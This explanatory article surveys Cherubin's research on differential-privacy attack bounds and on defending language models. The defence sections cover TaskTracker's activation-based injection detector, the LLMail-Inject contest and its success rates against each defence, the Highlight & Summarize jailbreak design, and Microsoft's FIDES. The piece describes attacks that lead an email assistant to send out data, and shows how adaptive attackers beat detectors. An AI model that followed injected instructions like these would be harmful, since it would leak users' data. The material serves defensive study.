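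The researchers also proved a general limit on reconstruction. With δ = 0, the probability of a successful reconstruction is at most e^ε times the success probability of the best guess without the model. Suppose the only unknown part of a record is a random four-digit PIN. A blind guess is right once in 10,000 times, so with ε = 5 an attacker can succeed at most 1.5% of the time. With the same ε, an attacker who starts from even odds could guess membership with up to 99.3% accuracy. A weak DP guarantee can therefore prevent reconstruction if the attacker is very uncertain about the record, but it gives much less protection if they have already narrowed it down to a few candidates.

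### Closed-form bounds

Developers usually calculate ε and δ with numerical programs called accountants. These programs can be slow and hard to implement correctly, and a given ε is hard to interpret in practice. In *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (2024), Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues instead derived a formula that directly gives an upper limit on the success of a particular attack.

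They treat training as a channel whose input is a secret and whose output is the model's weights after every step. In their membership game, the secret is which of several candidate records the developer added to the training data. The attacker knows all the other records. The proof has four steps:

1. By the earlier result on Bayes security, it is enough to consider the two candidates that are easiest to tell apart, at even odds.
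2. Suppose the attacker sees the candidate's own noisy gradient at every step. This tells them at least as much as the weights do, so a limit on this attacker also holds for the real one.
3. The candidate may or may not be in each batch, so over *T* steps its gradients follow a mixture of 2^T Gaussian distributions. The proof replaces the mixture with a single Gaussian centred on *p* times the candidate's gradients.
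4. A known formula gives the total variation distance between two such Gaussians. Clipped gradients have length at most *C*, so those of two candidates can differ by at most 2*C* at each step, when they point in opposite directions.

The result for Bayes security, β*, is

β* ≥ 1 − erf(p√T / (√2 σ)) − (approximation error)

Here erf is the error function, and the erf term is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls within p√T/σ standard deviations of its mean.

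Suppose a record is in every batch (*p* = 1), the clipping norm *C* is 1, the noise σ is 10 and there are 100 steps. Then p√T/σ = 1. A normal quantity falls within one standard deviation of its mean 68% of the time, so the Bayes security β* is about 0.32, and an attacker facing even odds is right at most 84% of the time. There is no approximation error here because the record is in every batch. If the attacker instead has to tell whether one record was present or absent, the gradients differ by at most *C* instead of 2*C*, and the same calculation gives a Bayes security of 0.62 and an accuracy of at most 69%.

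In ordinary training *p* is small, and the approximation error matters. The proof shows how fast this error can grow but not its exact size, so the formula, which leaves the error out, is an estimate. Cherubin and colleagues checked it against the PLD accountant. With *p* = 0.001 and σ of at least 1, the two differed by at most 0.01 for up to 50 passes through the data, and by about 0.02 at 100 passes. They advise against using the formula when σ is below 1. The formula was orders of magnitude faster than the accountant, which mainly helps developers compare many settings before training. To get a β* of 0.98 over 5,000 steps, for example, *p* should be about 0.00035σ.

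Bounding the attack's success directly can also give a tighter limit than deriving one from ε. In one of their experiments, ε was about 0.5 and β* about 0.9, so an attacker facing even odds that a record was in the training data is right at most 55% of the time. The best general conversion from ε to accuracy gives a limit of 62%. But the formula is less precise for attackers who rarely mistake non-members for members. In one example with a 1% false positive rate, it gave a limit of 3.8% of members identified, whereas a slower method gave 1.2%.

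In attribute inference, the attacker tries to tell apart two versions of the same record, whose gradients may be very similar. The membership bound is still the best one that holds for every model, because a model could exist in which changing the attribute reverses the gradient. Cherubin and colleagues therefore measure the difference during training. At each step, they try every possible value of the attribute for each record in the batch and note the largest change in the gradient. They then use these changes in the formula instead of the worst case, 2*C*.

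They tested this on US census data, where the secret was age, and on shopping records, where it was one purchase. For the most accurate census model, β* was 0.93 for attributes and 0.88 for membership. For the shopping model, it was 0.99 and 0.87. A developer who only wants to protect attributes could therefore add less noise. The measurements make training much slower, although an approximation cut the extra time about tenfold and changed β* by only about 0.005 on the census data. Publishing the attribute bound may also reveal membership, because the largest gradient change can depend on whether a particular record was in the training data.

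All these bounds assume that the attacker sees the weights after every step. This is plausible in federated learning, where several parties train a model together, but not when a company trains a model privately and releases only the result. The researchers tried and failed to find a tighter bound for the second case, because a record used early in training affects the gradients of all the other records later. A large gap remains between the theoretical limits and the best known attacks on final models, and it isn't clear how much of it is due to loose bounds and how much to weak attacks.

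*Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) removes the need for the Gaussian approximation in a variant of DP-SGD that assigns records to batches differently. Its bound holds at every noise level, including those below 1, but is somewhat loose. In nine test cases, the formula gave noise levels 7.4% to 16.7% higher than an exact numerical calculation did. Using the exact value made the trained models 0.43 to 2.38 percentage points more accurate.

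### Unequal risk

The average risk can hide a much higher risk for some people. In *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, Kulynych, Yaghini, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) studied how the risk differs between groups. They proved that the best attacker's advantage equals the total variation distance between the model's behaviour on training records and on new ones. A model can therefore have the same average error on both and still reveal who was in its training data, for example if its errors on new data are concentrated on a few people. Because this distance can differ between groups, so can their risk.

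On artificial data with a majority group of 2,500, the gap in risk between the two groups was largest when the minority group was smallest. The gaps were under two percentage points, but most were statistically significant. Such gaps are hard to measure accurately. One common attack gave an estimated leak of about 4% for a group of 50 people even when the model didn't depend on its training data at all, because the attack used information about the training set that a real attacker wouldn't have. Differential privacy limits the gap between groups but can make the model much less accurate.

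Later studies found similar patterns. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), models leaked more about minority groups on every dataset tested. Differential privacy reduced the risk but sometimes made the model much less useful for these groups. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, by Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, covers attribute inference, where an attack that does badly overall may still work well on particular groups.

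### Large language models

The closed-form bounds cover only models trained with DP-SGD. For a language model trained without added noise, researchers have to rely on attacks. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran one of the strongest known attacks on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attack compares the target with many reference models, which takes a great deal of computation. It had limited success in practical settings, ranking a random training text above a random new one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

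This result may not hold for today's leading models, which are far larger. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found that different attacks tend to identify different records, so a weak result from one attack is only modest reassurance.

Even with DP-SGD, a privacy bound for one record may understate the risk to someone whose writing appears in many documents, because every document can affect the weights. Salem and colleagues describe a separate game for this case, in which the attacker has a person's whole collection of records and guesses whether the developer trained on it.

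## Defending language models against prompt injection and jailbreaks

There are two broad ways to protect an LLM application from hostile text, and Cherubin has worked on both. A detector tries to recognise the text and block it. A secure design doesn't have to recognise an attack, because it limits which text can reach the important part of the system or what that part can do. Cherubin helped develop TaskTracker, a detector for indirect prompt injection, and then helped run a public contest in which hundreds of people attacked TaskTracker and other defences. He later helped develop Highlight & Summarize, a chatbot design that protects against jailbreaks.

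### Detecting task drift

Injected instructions are hard to detect because instructions have no fixed form. An email that asks a professor to review a thesis chapter contains an instruction, but it is harmless unless an AI assistant acts on it. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay, Cherubin and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to detect how the model reacts to a text.

Cherubin and his co-authors define task drift as any departure from the user's instructions caused by outside data. Even a harmless injected instruction counts, because the model should never treat data as instructions. They compare this to a rule in some operating systems that memory may be either writable or executable, but never both.

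TaskTracker uses the model's activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text:

1. Give the model only the user's task, in a template that asks it to list the requests it is about to carry out. Record the activations at the end of the input.
2. Do the same with the user's task followed by the outside text.
3. Subtract the first activations from the second to get the difference, Δ.
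4. Pass Δ to a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes the probability of an injected task as 1/(1 + e^−(w·Δ + b)). It learns the weights w and the constant b from examples.

The check takes fairly little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text. Subtracting the first activations gives the probe a baseline for each user's task, which helps it with tasks that weren't in its training data.

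Abdelnabi and her co-authors trained the probes on 418,110 clean examples and as many poisoned ones. Each clean example paired a task with a paragraph of text. The poisoned version had an extra instruction, such as a trivia question, at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph. The test set had 31,134 examples of each kind. Its injected tasks included jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks, none of which were in the training data.

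The measure of TaskTracker's performance is AUC, the probability that a random poisoned example gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With the best layer tested, AUC was between 0.994 and 0.999 on six models: Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, two sizes of Llama-3 and two of Phi-3. On a harder private dataset, with longer documents, more languages and subtler injections, TaskTracker's Phi-3 14B probe had an AUC of 0.934, compared with 0.959 for Microsoft's commercial text classifier, Prompt Shields. Retraining on similar data raised TaskTracker's AUC to 0.989.

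*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) warns against judging detectors by AUC alone. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean emails. If one email in 10,000 is an attack, the detector raises about 100 false alarms for every attack it catches.

A probe can also score well for the wrong reasons, such as reacting to any question in the text. To test for this, the researchers put the same questions into both poisoned and clean examples. The poisoned examples included an instruction to answer the question, while the clean ones worked it in naturally ("you may be wondering..."). Probes on the first two layers tested did little better than chance, but those on later layers still scored at least 0.989. Another strength of TaskTracker, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), is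 that its before-and-after comparison holds the conversation fixed.

It is less clear whether TaskTracker detects what the model will do. With a second version of the detector, strong warnings to ignore instructions in a text reduced the signal to the level of clean text. But the signal was about equally strong whether or not the model carried out the injected task. The researchers say they don't know exactly what the activations capture.

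They also tried two simple adaptive attacks, and both failed. *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections* (2026) later found that detectors of this kind are highly vulnerable to adaptive attackers.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

Microsoft ran LLMail-Inject, a contest to test defences against attackers who could adapt, and Cherubin was one of its core organisers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes the results. Contestants attacked a simulated email assistant. Each submission was one email to an imaginary user, who then asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them. An attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, the defence didn't flag it, and the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address without the user asking for it.

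Contestants knew which defence they faced. They couldn't see the assistant's replies, but after each attempt the website showed them which stages they had passed. In the most demanding of the four scenarios, their email first had to turn up in a search, and the assistant then had to send out a profit forecast from another email.

The first phase ran from 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025 and had 40 levels, each combining a scenario, a defence and one of two models, Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini. Of 370,724 submissions, 3,018 succeeded (0.8%). The second phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025 and had 24 levels with improved defences. Of 90,916 submissions, 306 succeeded (0.3%).

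The success rates per team look much worse. The table covers the most demanding scenario with GPT-4o-mini in phase 1.

| Defence | How it works | Share of teams that beat it, among those that tried |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | Classifies the text, after training on a private dataset | 60% |
| Spotlighting | Marks emails as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in them | 53% |
| TaskTracker | Compares activations before and after the model reads the emails | 44% |
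| LLM judge | Asks an LLM whether the emails contain an attack | 32% |
| All combined | Requires one email to get past every defence | 17% |

The success rate per attempt counts every failure, but a team has to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 0.8% chance of success, a team would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 98% chance in 500. But the attempts weren't independent, because teams learned from their failures and reused what worked. Failing carried no penalty, and teams made some submissions only to see how a defence would react. In this scenario, teams that eventually succeeded had first made an average of 55 attempts against Prompt Shield, 165 against TaskTracker and 535 against the LLM judge.

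The rate per attempt better reflects the risk from a single email sent blind, while the team rate better reflects the risk from a persistent attacker. But the team rates may overstate that risk, because they come from the 62 teams that tried all four scenarios, who were probably more committed than most. Those teams also got feedback that a real attacker might not have, and a real company might notice hundreds of blocked emails. However, the contest's winner said in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* that a real attacker would test on their own account first and could read the assistant's replies there.

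After the contest, the organisers ran the detectors on all 25,323 emails from phase 1 that had made the assistant call its email tool. Prompt Shield, two versions of TaskTracker and the LLM judge together flagged 99.8% of them. Yet about one team in six had beaten the combined defences when teams could adapt their attacks. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since one of the TaskTracker versions was newer, but they suggest how much a test on a fixed set of emails can overstate a defence's strength.

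In phase 2, nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but phase 2 had only a quarter as many submissions as phase 1 and left out the two scenarios that involved a search.

The Conformal Blocklist, one of the new defences in phase 2, draws on conformal prediction, Cherubin's original field. It blocks known attacks and paraphrases of them. For each known attack, an LLM writes several paraphrases, and the software measures how far each one is from the original in a numerical representation of meaning. The largest distance becomes the threshold for that attack. This limits how often a new paraphrase from the same LLM would get through, but the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the email in some other way.

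### Highlight & Summarize

Many company chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a collection of documents and give the relevant ones to an LLM along with the user's question. A hostile user can try to make such a chatbot produce offensive text, promise a discount or do unrelated work at the company's expense. Here the user is the attacker and the documents are trustworthy, the reverse of LLMail-Inject.

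Cherubin and Paverd (2025), in *Highlight & Summarize*, split the chatbot in two so that the LLM that writes the answer never sees the question:

1. The highlighter reads the question and the documents, and selects relevant passages.
2. An ordinary program checks that each passage appears word for word in the documents, has at least a minimum number of words, and doesn't overlap with another passage.
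3. The summarizer, an LLM, receives only these passages. It guesses what question they answer and writes a reply.

A user may still jailbreak the highlighter, but all it can pass on is text from the company's own documents.

Cherubin and Paverd prove a limit on how much this lets an attacker control. Let P be the set of inputs that the summarizer can receive. Let C be the set of outputs that at least one of these inputs produces with probability β or more. Then

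|C| ≤ |P|/β

The proof takes two lines:

- For any one input, the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, so at most 1/β outputs can have a probability of β or more.
- Each of the |P| inputs therefore contributes at most 1/β outputs to C, which makes at most |P|/β in total.

If a document has 1,000 words and the highlighter may choose one passage of 5 to 100 words, there are 996 possible passages of five words, 995 of six, and so on down to 901 of 100, for a total of 91,056. With β = 0.5, the attacker can control at most 182,112 outputs. By comparison, someone who can type any five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10²⁰ possible inputs.

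The number grows quickly if the highlighter can choose more than one passage. Two passages from the same document allow up to about four billion pairs. An attacker who can try many times may also be satisfied with an output that appears only 1% of the time, and setting β to 0.01 to reflect this raises the limit for a single passage to about 9.1 million.

To test the design, Cherubin and Paverd entered 1,028 successful attack prompts from LLMail-Inject as user questions. They gave the chatbot a simulated email tool that users shouldn't be able to trigger. The prompts triggered it in 81% of cases with ordinary RAG, 93% with the highlighter alone and 0% with the full design. The 0% is almost guaranteed, since the summarizer never receives the prompts, which were also written to attack a different system.

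An adaptive attacker would instead try to make the highlighter choose passages that mislead the summarizer. Cherubin and Paverd describe such an attack, which forms a new sentence from single words in a document, and explain how the minimum passage length prevents it. They support this with an example but don't report a success rate.

### Quality of the answers

The most accurate version of the design, Two Steps, has an LLM answer the question first and then select the passages needed for that answer. On RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and events, an LLM judge marked 95% of Two Steps' answers correct, compared with 94% for ordinary RAG. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, the figures were 89% and 86%.

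Cherubin and Paverd also had an LLM compare answers in pairs, and turned the results into Elo scores like those of chess players.

| System | Elo on RepliQA | Elo on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 1104 | 1197 |
| Two Steps | 1098 | 1104 |
| Structured (answers and selects in one step) | 1105 | 1181 |
| Baseline (only selects passages) | 1145 | 1099 |
| Span (gives only the start and end of each passage) | 1170 | 854 |

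These Elo scores are higher for ordinary RAG than for Two Steps on both datasets, although the paper's discussion states the opposite. In direct comparisons, however, the judge preferred Two Steps more often, by 4,967 to 3,909 on RepliQA and 1,614 to 1,539 on BioASQ, with thousands of ties. The two systems are probably about equally good on questions that the documents can answer.

Two Steps did much worse on questions that the documents could not answer. It declined only 1% of them, compared with 24% for ordinary RAG and 40% for the Structured version. This is a serious weakness for a company worried about what its chatbot might promise. Two Steps was also slow, taking 8.7 seconds per question compared with 0.8 for ordinary RAG.

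### Where the guarantee stops

The bound limits how many outputs an attacker can control, but those outputs could still be harmful. Suppose an airline's policy says "You are entitled to a full refund if we cancel your flight". The first seven words are a valid passage if the minimum is five, and a summarizer given only those words may well promise everyone a refund. A minimum of ten words would keep part of the condition, but other documents may have longer misleading passages. Cherubin and Paverd suggest scanning the documents in advance for dangerous passages. This is much easier than anticipating everything a user might type, although they leave efficient methods to future work.

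The documents also have to be trustworthy. If an attacker can add a document, the summarizer may receive the attacker's instructions word for word, so the design wouldn't protect an email assistant from indirect prompt injection.

Questions that require reasoning are another problem. If an employee asks for the total of their annual leave and public holidays, the highlighter can find both numbers, but the summarizer has no indication that it should add them. The design is better suited to factual questions about policies, legal documents and FAQs.

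Cherubin and Paverd tested only single prompts, so they have no evidence about multi-turn jailbreaks such as Crescendo. If the summarizer starts afresh each turn and receives only the new passages, the bound applies to every turn, and the user can't gradually steer the summarizer over the conversation. The user would still get more attempts and could combine several replies into something misleading. A follow-up such as "What about part-time staff?" makes sense only with the earlier conversation. The highlighter could safely use that conversation, but giving the user's earlier messages to the summarizer would break the guarantee.

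### Microsoft's defences and newer designs

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* describes Microsoft's use of both probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Spotlighting and Prompt Shields are probabilistic. The deterministic measures include access controls and blocking known ways of sending data out, such as web images whose addresses contain stolen text. Some actions require the user's approval. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft lists TaskTracker as research, not as a deployed defence.

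It also lists FIDES, a system that Manuel Costa and colleagues introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES labels each piece of data by whether it is trusted and who may see it. Data derived from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels, and ordinary software checks the labels before the model can use a tool. In LLMail-Inject, for example, a stranger's email would count as untrusted, and a rule could stop the assistant from sending mail after reading it, even if the email's instructions led the model to try.

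The labels can also prevent accidental leaks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who has one email from Priya with confidential sales figures and another from Marco asking about them. Alex is the only person who may read both emails, so the assistant can't send Marco a reply based on them without approval.

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the software treats data as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label its source. Once the model has read anything untrusted, the rest of the session normally counts as untrusted. An assistant that answers strangers' emails may therefore have to keep asking for permission, and users may start approving requests without reading them.

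*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) proposes a more flexible check than FIDES, which applies fixed rules. It argues that inspecting text that an attacker controls can't guarantee that a model keeps to its task. Its defence instead uses reasoning to check whether each tool call follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite. This could let an assistant reply to a stranger when the user has asked it to, but the check relies on judgement and can make mistakes.
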